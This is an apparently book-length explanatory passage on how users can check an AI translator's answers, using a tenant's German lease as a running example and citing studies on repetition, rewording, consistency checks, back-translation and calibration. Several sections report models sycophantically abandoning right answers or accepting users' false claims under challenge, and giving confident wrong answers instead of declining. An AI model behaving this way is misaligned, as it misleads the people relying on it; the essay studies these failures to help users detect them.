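Agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs by 53 people on a graduate course, who collected fifty answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% overall. GPT-4.1's answers were more consistent than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but no more accurate. The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model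 versions, but a smaller rerun with fixed versions gave a similar result. An exploratory check also found the same overconfidence in Claude models up to Opus 4.7.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to make their errors more repeatable. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of maths problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of problems they got wrong more than half the time fell from 37% to 14% on average. Someone using a reasoning model will therefore see fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to expose by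 asking again.

An error can also return when the documents change. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI assistants for mortgage lenders, has two sets of documents for each question-and-answer pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 10.7 times as likely to make an error on the second set after an error on the first as after a correct answer. For GPT-5.5 the figure was 6.8. Part of this must be because some questions are harder than others, but when the researchers read Gemini's errors, they also found mistaken rules, such as the assumption that all wire transfers are international. Misreading *grundsätzlich* would be an error of this kind.

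### New chats and second guesses

It is better to repeat a question in a new chat, because repeating it in the same chat can make an answer look more stable than it is. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, inserted verdicts on moral questions into conversations with current models, choosing verdicts that each model gave in only a minority of fresh attempts. When asked again in the same conversation, the models gave a different verdict only about half as often as they did in fresh attempts, and only about 40% as often if the inserted verdict came with an explanation.

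People's first answers influence their second ones too. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to guess figures such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, and later to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. But a second guess made straight away was worth only about a tenth as much as a guess from someone else. After three weeks it was worth about a third as much, perhaps because people had partly forgotten their first guess. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig found in 2009 that people could gain more from a second guess by first assuming their earlier one was wrong and thinking about why.

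A new chat starts without the earlier answer, so there is no need to wait three weeks before asking again. But averaging the answers from several chats improves accuracy little, because they share most of their error, as Fortuna and Bertalanič found. Averaging also makes sense only for estimates. If one answer is thirty days and another is ninety, the average is sixty, which might not be in any version of the clause.

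### Rewording the question

Rewording a question can bring out a right answer that repeating it doesn't. A classic example in people is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", even though they know that Noah built the ark.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested this with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They reworded factual questions without adding any hints, and also varied the instructions and the randomness of the answers. With about ten rewordings, at least one variation produced the right answer for 62% of the questions that a model had first got wrong. For 36%, every variation produced a wrong answer with no sign of doubt. (The remaining 2% produced an expression of uncertainty but never the right answer.)

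The right answer was usually in the minority, though. For a typical question that some rewording could fix, only 17% of the thirty rewordings got the right answer from Gemma, and 13% from Llama. If each rewording has a 17% chance of success, three will include at least one right answer only 43% of the time, and ten will 84% of the time. Even then, a majority vote would probably pick the wrong answer. If nine wordings give thirty days and one gives ninety, the tenant has reason to doubt thirty but can't assume that ninety is right.

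When the researchers told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of errors that stayed wrong and confident in every variation fell from 36% to 4%. For most of the other errors, the model now expressed uncertainty in at least one variation. To know how much weight to give this, the tenant would also need to know how often the same instruction makes the model doubt right answers.

The tenant can't reword the German, but they can vary the request. They could ask "How long after giving notice can I move out?" in one chat and "What does clause 14 require?" in another, or paste in the clause alone and then the whole lease. They shouldn't mention thirty days in any of these.

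They could also ask for a translation into Spanish, which they speak. This might expose an error made in writing the English, such as a wrong number, but it is less likely to expose a misunderstanding of the German. If the translator misreads *grundsätzlich*, it could write "always" in English and *siempre* in Spanish, and the two translations would agree. If the translations disagree, the English might still be right, because the translator's Spanish could be worse than its English.

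### "Are you sure?"

Challenging an answer is the easiest check, but it can make a model abandon a right answer. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites earlier work in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after being asked "are you sure?", and accuracy dropped by 17% on average. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the same neutral question changed 4% to 11% of answers, while explicit false claims from users changed 15% to 34%. The tests used different models and tasks, so the difference alone doesn't show that models have become steadier.

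A reversal rate doesn't show whether the challenge helped, because some reversals correct mistakes and others introduce them. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) counted both kinds in small open models that answered multiple-choice questions. After each answer, a scripted user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

One of the models, Qwen3-4B, was right 66% of the time at first. When it had room for a long reply, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. For every 100 questions, it lost about 9 right answers and gained about 15. When the replies had to be very short, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and accuracy did not improve. Challenging an answer is therefore more useful if the user lets the model work through the problem again before it replies.

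From these figures, Qwen3-4B's first answer was wrong 34% of the time overall, at least 62% of the time when it changed its answer, and at most 25% of the time when it didn't. The exact values of the last two depend on how often it replaced one wrong answer with another.

Whether the user should adopt the final answer is a separate matter. Let a be the model's initial accuracy, k the share of right answers it abandons, and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. The challenge changes accuracy by

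(1 − a)c − ak

which is positive only if a is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B the limit is 76%, comfortably above its initial accuracy. But if a translator that was right 95% of the time changed its answers at the same rates, a user who always adopted the final answer would lose about 11 percentage points of accuracy. Even when the translator changed its answer, the first one would have been right at least 72% of the time. A tenant with a good translator should therefore treat a change as a reason to look further, without switching to the new answer.

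A challenge may be less useful for plain facts. *Not One Belief* (2026) studied short factual answers and found that empty challenges made models abandon right answers. Neither empty challenges nor asking again corrected wrong ones. One possible reason is that a model can redo a calculation but can't work out a fact it never learned.

Current models also differ widely in how they react to challenges. Huang and Zhang tested eleven, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and compared each challenged conversation with an identical one without the challenge. On moral questions, a user who stated the opposite opinion with fair confidence shifted GPT-5 mini's verdicts by 38 percentage points, while a mild challenge that didn't state an opinion shifted them by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the mild challenge had the larger effect, 22 points against 13. Opus 5's verdicts didn't change, however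 uncertain the question. If a translator never changes its answers under challenge, the tenant learns nothing when it sticks to thirty days.

When challenged, most models changed their answers more readily on questions they answered inconsistently in fresh attempts. A challenge and a repeated question therefore partly detect the same uncertainty, and the tenant shouldn't count them as two separate tests. But models also abandoned some verdicts they had given in all 21 fresh attempts, so a change under challenge doesn't prove that the original answer was unstable.

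Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could tell which answers were right. Under a mild challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 65 percentage points more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. It often wrote out the calculation again, and when it did, it usually reached the right answer. When the user stated the opposite opinion, Haiku 4.5 was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. If its reply showed no new calculation, it abandoned its answer 98% of the time.

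A user can see this difference in the reply. A new calculation gives some reason to take a changed answer seriously, while an apology followed by the opposite answer gives very little. An apology doesn't always mean the answer has changed, either. OLMo-2 7B, one of the models in Lee's tests, opened 80% of its long replies with a concession but abandoned only about 20% of its right answers. The tenant can also test whether the translator agrees with whatever it is told, by suggesting thirty days in one new chat, sixty in another and ninety in a third. If it accepts all three, its agreement is not evidence for any of them.

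## Looking for contradictions between answers

The tenant can also ask different questions whose answers limit one another. In one chat, they paste in the lease and ask how much notice clause 14 requires, and the translator answers thirty days. In another, they ask when the lease would end if they gave notice on 1 March, and it answers 31 May. Thirty days from 1 March is 31 March, so even without knowing any German, the tenant can see that the two answers seem inconsistent.

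Looking for contradictions can expose an error that repeating a question misses. The translator might answer "thirty days" every time someone asks about the notice period, yet give a date that doesn't match when asked to work one out. As with repetition, it is better to ask each question in a new chat.

### What a contradiction proves

Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain on Saturday (A), a 50% chance of rain on Sunday (B), and a 40% chance of rain at some point in the weekend (A or B). These can't all be right, because any correct set of probabilities satisfies

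max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))

If the chance of rain on Saturday is 60%, the chance of rain at some point in the weekend must be at least 60%, because Saturday is part of the weekend.

Anyone who could bet against this forecaster at its own odds would be sure to make money. For 40 cents, you could buy a ticket from the forecaster that pays €1 if it rains at any time during the weekend. You could then sell the forecaster a ticket for 60 cents that pays €1 if it rains on Saturday. If it rains on Saturday, you owe €1 and receive €1. If it doesn't, you owe nothing. You keep at least 20 cents either way.

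The contradiction means that either the weekend figure is too low or the Saturday and Sunday figures are both too high. If each forecast independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, an error in the weekend figure alone would be nine times as likely as errors in just the other two (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 against 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9). But a model that overestimates rain on Saturday probably overestimates it on Sunday too, so the contradiction is only weak evidence against the weekend figure.

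Averaging contradictory answers doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, imagine a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Changing both figures to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, the change improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it wrong.

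The tenant must also check that the answers really conflict. If another clause rules out leaving before the end of May, both thirty days and 31 May could be right.

### Chess positions, forecasts and bail decisions

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr looked for contradictions in AI models' answers to questions that people can't grade. They found groups of questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, whatever those answers are, and checked whether the model's answers were related in that way.

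One example is Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. People can't reliably judge whether its evaluation of a position is correct, but anyone who knows the rules can see that rotating or mirroring the board shouldn't change the evaluation if there are no pawns and castling isn't possible. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In a test of 200,000 such positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed the evaluation by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In another test, Leela gave a player a 68% chance of winning, but 0% after the player made the move Leela had recommended.

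These large errors were rare, so finding them took many tests. A program that searched for bad positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. A tenant with one evening and a few questions could easily miss such errors.

The language models of the time contradicted themselves much more often. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, for the probability that it wouldn't. The two should add up to 100%, but for 10.9% of the questions the sum was off by more than 20 percentage points. Rewording a question moved the forecast by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, discrepancies this large fell to 2.9% for opposites but rose to 17.3% for rewordings. A model that passes one kind of check may therefore still fail another.

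They also asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse and changed nothing else. A reader can see that something has gone wrong without knowing whether the suspect deserved bail.

More recent models still contradict themselves. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with access to web search, asking it each question separately. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the total was typically off by about 22 percentage points (the root mean square). When exactly one of several outcomes had to happen, the total was typically off by about 47 points. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that most models correctly handled outcomes that exclude or imply one another.

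### Do consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested whether AI forecasters that contradict themselves more are also less accurate. They checked forecasts against ten logical rules and measured each contradiction by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against it. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. A positive correlation between the two measures therefore means that forecasters with larger contradictions tended to make worse forecasts.

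| Rule | Correlation on prediction-market questions | Correlation on questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Limits on P(A and B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Limits on P(A or B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The first rule was a good guide to accuracy on both sets of questions. The rule from the weekend example was almost useless as a guide, although breaking either rule proves an error. This may be because some rules are easy to satisfy without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything never contradicts itself on opposites or rewordings. But it breaks the first rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

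These correlations are across forecasters, not individual forecasts, so the tenant can't use them to tell whether clause 14 is wrong. The researchers also tested a limited selection of models, and some of the correlation probably exists because stronger models are better at both consistency and forecasting.

Removing contradictions doesn't reliably remove errors. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to fit some of the rules, the forecasts became more consistent on those rules but not reliably more accurate. With GPT-5.1, Yuan and colleagues moved each group of forecasts to the nearest consistent set, which improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Another method, which used a language model without extra training, also made the forecasts fully consistent but worsened the score by 4%.

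Their own method worked better. They trained a small model to revise related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each one. The revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% when the model couldn't see the reasoning, which evidently helped it decide which forecasts to change. A tenant who finds a contradiction could likewise ask how the translator reached each answer. If it got 31 May by quoting another clause and thirty days without quoting anything, the tenant at least has a clause to look at.

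Contradictions may also become a weaker warning as models improve. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews several ways of training models to give more coherent probabilities. If such training removes contradictions faster than it removes errors, a larger share of the remaining errors will pass these checks. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) repaired contradictions in models' answers about time and space but found no effective way to make the answers both consistent and true.

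### Witnesses who contradict themselves

If the translator contradicts itself about the notice period, the tenant has to decide whether to still believe what it says about the deposit. Courts face the same problem with human witnesses. *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy* reports a survey in which potential jurors considered conflict with a witness's earlier statements the strongest sign of inaccuracy. In-Mind's *Seeing and Believing* describes how lawyers use such conflicts to discredit witnesses, and how US courts instruct juries to consider consistency when they judge a witness's credibility.

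A jury goes too far if it dismisses everything a witness said because of one contradiction. Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell (2009), in *The Relation between Consistency and Accuracy of Eyewitness Testimony*, distinguish the contradicted detail from the account as a whole. A contradiction is a good sign that the detail in question is wrong, but a much poorer guide to whether the rest is accurate. If a witness first says that the getaway car was blue and later that it was green, at least one of those statements is wrong. The witness may still have described the robber's coat correctly, because people can remember one detail well and another badly.

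The type of inconsistency also matters. A witness who mentions a hat only in the second interview has added a detail without contradicting the first account. CREST's guide *When does inconsistency matter* advises interviewers to identify the type first, because only some types are associated with a higher chance of memory error.

The cause of a contradiction determines how much it should lower trust in an AI's other answers. If the translator misread a number in clause 14, its translation of the deposit clause may be fine, but if it misunderstood *grundsätzlich*, every clause that contains the word is doubtful. The tenant can find those clauses by searching the German text for the word, even without knowing German.

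### Consistent answers that are all wrong

In a German lease, the *Mieter* is the tenant and the *Vermieter* is the landlord. If the translator swaps the two throughout, it will give wrong answers about who must repair the heating, who may enter the flat and how much notice each side must give, but the answers will not contradict each other. The tenant would discover the swap only by comparing the translation with something they already know, such as who pays the rent.

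There are far more consistent accounts than true ones. If a lease settles ten unrelated yes/no points, there are 1,024 possible sets of answers. All of them are consistent, but only one is right. When the points are related, some of the false sets contradict themselves, but seldom all of them.

AI models can produce false accounts that are internally consistent. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on questions from a graduate economics exam, with an irrelevant passage added to some of the questions. The passage made the models less accurate, but their explanations remained coherent and their answers consistent, so looking for contradictions would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

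Computer science has an exact version of this problem. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, considered how to test a program without having a second, trusted program to compare it with. One of their tests applies to programs that should compute a linear function, which here means a function f with the property

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

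The user picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks whether the first two results add up to the third. If the inputs are strings of zeros and ones and the program fails this check for a share ε of all pairs, it differs from some linear function on at most a share ε of inputs. By the 3/n rule for clean records, passing 300 random tests in a row would give 95% confidence that the program matches some linear function on at least 99% of inputs.

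But the program may compute the wrong linear function. Suppose it should double numbers but triples them instead. For inputs 4 and 5 it gives 12 and 15, which add up to 27, and for 9 it also gives 27. It will pass every such test.

Moshkovitz (2016), in *Linearity Testing*, describes all the linear functions that turn a string of n zeros and ones into a single 0 or 1. Each of them has the form

f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

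where the a's are themselves zeros and ones, and even sums count as 0 and odd sums as 1. There are 2ⁿ such functions, or more than a million when n is 20, and the test can't distinguish between them. To find out which one the program computes, the user needs its value for each string that contains a single 1, because the value for a 1 in position i is aᵢ. To find out whether it is the right function, the user must know what those values should be.

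In the doubling example, one known value would be enough, since doubling turns 1 into 2. There is a complication, because the program could be right almost everywhere and still wrong about 1. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains how the test's inventors dealt with such isolated errors. Instead of running the program P on x directly, the user picks a random r and calculates

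P(x + r) − P(r)

For a linear function this equals f(x). If the program is wrong on 1% of inputs, the calculation is wrong at most about 2% of the time. The user can repeat it with other values of r and take the most common result.

A translator can make the same kind of error as the tripling program. If it always translates *Monat* as "week" instead of "month", every sum of periods in the lease will still work, since one week and two weeks add up to three weeks. The tenant can catch this error if they know one of the periods, for example that they agreed to pay rent monthly. But most translation errors don't follow such a simple rule, so one correct value doesn't show that the rest of the lease is translated correctly.

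### When agreement between reports is evidence

Agreement can still be strong evidence in the right conditions. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects for a theft. A witness names the right one 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If this witness names Smith, the chance that Smith did it is 40%. If a second, independent witness of the same quality also names Smith, it becomes

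0.4² / (0.4² + 9 × (0.6/9)²) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 80%

Two witnesses who are usually wrong can therefore make a strong case together, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance.

In *Against Coherence* (2005), the philosopher Erik Olsson emphasised that agreement between witnesses strengthens the evidence only if the witnesses are independent and each report is worth something by itself. Suppose two witnesses both name Smith, but each picked a name at random. Each would have named Smith 10% of the time whether or not he was guilty, so their agreement leaves the chance that he did it at 10%.

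Even when both conditions hold, reports that fit together better aren't always more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Olsson proved a similar result. Imagine three independent witnesses who each assert a different statement. Let a₀ be the chance, before they speak, that all three statements are true, and let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the chances that exactly one, two or three are false. Let x be the chance that a witness would assert their statement if it were false, divided by the chance that they would assert it if it were true. After the reports, the chance that all three statements are true is

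a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

The following invented cases show what can happen:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All true, before the reports | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one false | 20% | 0% |
| Exactly two false | 0% | 90% |
| All false | 70% | 0% |
| All true, after reports from poor witnesses (x = 0.5) | 35% | 31% |
| All true, after reports from good witnesses (x = 0.1) | 83% | 92% |

The first set is more likely to be true if the witnesses are poor, and the second if they are good. The quality of the witnesses doesn't change how well the statements in each set fit together, so no measure of fit alone can rank the two sets correctly in both cases. The user also needs to know something about how reliable the witnesses are.

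The tenant's situation is worse, because all the answers come from one translator and aren't independent. Bovens and Hartmann also studied single sources and found that answers that fit together can be evidence that the source is reliable. Suppose the translator is equally likely to be reliable or to pick each answer at random from ten options. The tenant asks two questions whose correct answers must match. A reliable translator's answers will always match, and randomly picked answers will match 10% of the time. If the answers match, the chance that the translator is reliable rises from 50% to 91%.

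Matching answers are good evidence that a translator is reliable if a bad translator would answer at random. But if a bad translator misreads clause 14 once and works out everything else from that misreading, its answers will match too. Suppose a bad translator does this 90% of the time and otherwise answers at random. Its answers will then match 91% of the time, and a match raises the chance that the translator is reliable only from 50% to about 52%. Questions that the translator has to answer from different parts of the lease are therefore more useful than questions it can answer from its reading of one clause.

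### Translating the text back

People who can't read a translation often check it by back-translation, which means translating it back into the original language and comparing the result with the original. Suppose the tenant writes a letter in English that says "I will move out on 31 May". The AI translates it into German, and the tenant asks in a new chat for an English translation of the German. If the date comes back as 31 March, at least one of the two translations is wrong.

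Back-translation is much less useful for the lease itself, because the original is in German and the back-translation will be too. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) point out in *Should I Share this Translation?* that back-translation doesn't suit people who read only the language of the translation. The tenant could still compare the two German texts word by word, but this could mislead them. If the English correctly translates *grundsätzlich* as "as a rule", the back-translation might say *in der Regel*, which means the same but looks completely different. If the English wrongly says "on principle", the back-translation might say *grundsätzlich*, which matches the original exactly.

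Translating the English into German and back would give the tenant two texts they can read, but neither step uses the original lease. "Thirty days" would become *dreißig Tage* and then "thirty days" again, whatever the lease says.

Back-translation helps people who understand the original text, though unevenly. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023), Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues asked 65 doctors who knew no Chinese whether they would give patients Google's Chinese translations of hospital discharge instructions. One group saw back-translations, and the other saw an automatic rating of how well each translation preserved the meaning.

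The back-translation group was better at catching dangerous errors. For an instruction about how often to take two antibiotics, 94% correctly held back the bad translation, compared with 53% of the other group. But only 31% made the right decision about a sentence that told patients to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin. Overall, back-translation did not significantly improve the doctors' confidence-weighted accuracy, while the ratings did. The group with ratings was better at recognising translations that were safe to use.

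Ki and colleagues ran a similar test with 73 English speakers and 20 Spanish translations of Covid-19 guidance, half of them unsafe to share. With back-translation, people judged 71.6% of the translations correctly, significantly more than they had without it. Another group saw questions about the text, with answers from both the original and the back-translation, and judged 76.5% correctly. A third group read an AI's explanation of the translation's quality and changed a correct decision to a wrong one in 13.3% of decisions, compared with 7.2% in the back-translation group. In most groups, people still found good translations easier to recognise than bad ones.

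A back-translation can also hide an error by repairing it. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) planted 5,332 errors in translated manuals for farm machinery, in 24 languages, and had a small AI model translate the manuals back into English. The error was still visible in 81% of cases. After the model had trained on other manuals from the same manufacturer, its scores on standard measures of translation quality rose, but the share of errors still visible fell to 65%. For errors that weakened "must" to "should", it fell from 94% to 30%. One such error weakened an instruction in an Estonian manual that operators must collect used oil, and the trained model translated it back as "must" because it had learned what such manuals normally say.

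A translator that has seen many leases could do the same with the tenant's letter. If its German said the tenant "would like to" leave on 31 May, the back-translation might say "will", because people normally write that when they give notice. Two opposite mistakes can also cancel out when one model translates in both directions, as *M-GATE* (2026) acknowledges.

Larger models may hide fewer errors. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) reports that leading models told to translate faithfully keep awkward phrasing rather than correct it. It also reports that, across six versions of open models, scores based on back-translation had a rank correlation of 0.94 with users' ratings. As with the forecasters, this correlation is evidence about which model is better. Oksanen cites earlier work in which back-translation was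 a good guide to the quality of whole systems but a weak one for single sentences.

Back-translation can still help people decide which sentences to check first. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used it to rank 3,000 English translations of texts in Pali, an ancient Indian language. The 600 most suspicious translations contained 67.1% of the major errors. Only 23.2% of those 600 had a major error, but the rate among the other 2,400 was about 3%. The researchers didn't choose the passages at random, so these rates may not apply to other texts.

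How far a clean back-translation can be trusted also depends on how accurate the translator is. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* reports errors that could affect patients' care in 7% of sections that AI translated into Spanish and 92% of those it translated into Somali. Suppose back-translation flagged 81% of the sections with such errors and 24% of those without, the rates for Oksanen's model before its extra training. An unflagged Spanish section would then have about a 2% chance of containing such an error, and an unflagged Somali section about a 74% chance.

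The tenant can adapt the question table to the lease. They paste only the German text into one chat and only the English translation into another, and ask in English how long the notice period is. If one answer is ninety days and the other is thirty, the number probably changed in translation. They can also compare the figures in the two texts by eye. In Oksanen's test, a simple program that compared numbers and units caught every planted error of that kind, although it also flagged harmless differences in number formatting. Neither check will help with *grundsätzlich* if the translator misreads it in both chats.

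## Reading the advisor's confidence

The tenant can also ask the translator how sure it is. Suppose it answers that it is 95% sure clause 14 requires thirty days' notice. How much this should reassure the tenant depends on how often the translator is right when it gives 95%, and on whether it gives a lower figure when it is wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

An advisor is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and an advisor can have either property without the other.

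Suppose three translators each work through the same 100 clauses and get the same 80 right. They get 72 of the 75 ordinary clauses right, but only 8 of the 25 that contain legal terms. The translators differ only in the confidence they state (all figures are invented):

| | Confidence on ordinary clauses (96% right) | Confidence on clauses with legal terms (32% right) | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
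| Translator A | 80% | 80% | Yes | 0.5 |
| Translator B | 96% | 32% | Yes | 0.875 |
| Translator C | 99% | 95% | No | 0.875 |

Translator A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't flag any errors. Translator B assigns 32% confidence to its translations of 25 clauses, which contain 17 of the 20 errors. A tenant could take those clauses to a lawyer and sign the lease with fewer worries about the rest.

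Translator C separates right answers from wrong ones as well as B does when measured by AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidence figures. But a tenant who asks C only about clause 14 and gets 95% can't tell that 95% is C's low figure. The tenant could find out by asking C for its confidence on all forty clauses of the lease.

The tenant probably can't look up how well calibrated their translator is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, read the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports gave results on dozens of tests, but none gave a measure of calibration.

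### Visible and hidden signs of doubt

A user can ask the advisor for a percentage, and can notice hedging ("this probably means"), refusals and the length of an answer. Chat apps usually hide the model's activations and the probabilities it assigns to each token. As a rough substitute for the token probabilities, a user can ask the same question in several new chats and see how much the answers vary.

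Apparent signs of doubt often have other causes. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models had to recall particular words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. Most of their refusals were about copyright. A tenant who asks an AI translator about a standard German lease form could likewise get a refusal because of copyright, however well the translator reads German.

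The standard warning that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't help users find them, because it appears with right and wrong answers alike. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how users respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had weak and mixed effects.

An advisor can also mislead by leaving out a hedge. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Where the rules differ between the UK's four nations, several chatbots gave one answer as if it applied to all of them. Someone in Scotland could get the English rule with no sign that Scotland's is different.

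### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

The results for recent models vary a lot. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and the probability that it was correct. They used the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who guessed among the four options and always gave 25% would score about 0.19.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367. Nearly all its confidence figures were close to 25% or above 80%, and it was badly overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling words from books. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on every type of question.

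Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, so its actual score shows that its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Part of this was easy because a quarter of the questions were unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model only has to recognise such a question to give it low confidence, which is easier than telling a correct reading of *grundsätzlich* from an incorrect one.

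Refusals have also become more informative in some models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested factual recall in fields such as law and health, and let models decline to answer. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% of the questions right. On 81% of the rest, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Its answers were therefore wrong more often than right, by about 49 to 39.

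Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% right. Its net score of 67, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. So even this model gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon did so for only 4% of the questions they didn't get right.

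A low share of wrong answers doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a share of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have 0%. If the tenant's translator behaved like Gemini 4 Carbon, the fact that it answered at all would be good evidence that the answer was right, but it would be weak evidence if the translator behaved like GPT-5.

Confidence was much too high in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. They removed 13 after an audit, mostly because someone had already solved the problem or because the wording was faulty. The model then tried to solve the remaining 87:

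| Stated chance of solving | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

On average, the AI gave itself a 61.7% chance of solving a problem, but it solved only nine of the 87, or 10.3%. The researchers say that it often mistook a plausible first step for a complete proof. Its figures still helped to rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. It had given at least 75% to four of the nine problems it solved and to 13 of the 78 it didn't, so a figure that high was about 2.7 times as likely for a problem it solved as for one it didn't. The AUROC and this ratio are rough because there were only nine successes. The AI was also predicting whether it could solve a problem, which is different from judging an answer it has already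 given.

As with Translator C, comparing this model's confidence figures is more useful than taking any one of them at face value. Low figures deserve the most attention. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a chatbot's report of low confidence is a good sign that its answer can't be trusted. But such reports can be rare. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three small reasoning models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers to maths problems, and that their confidence clustered at a few high values even when their answers were wrong.

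### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers trace such guesses to two stages of training.

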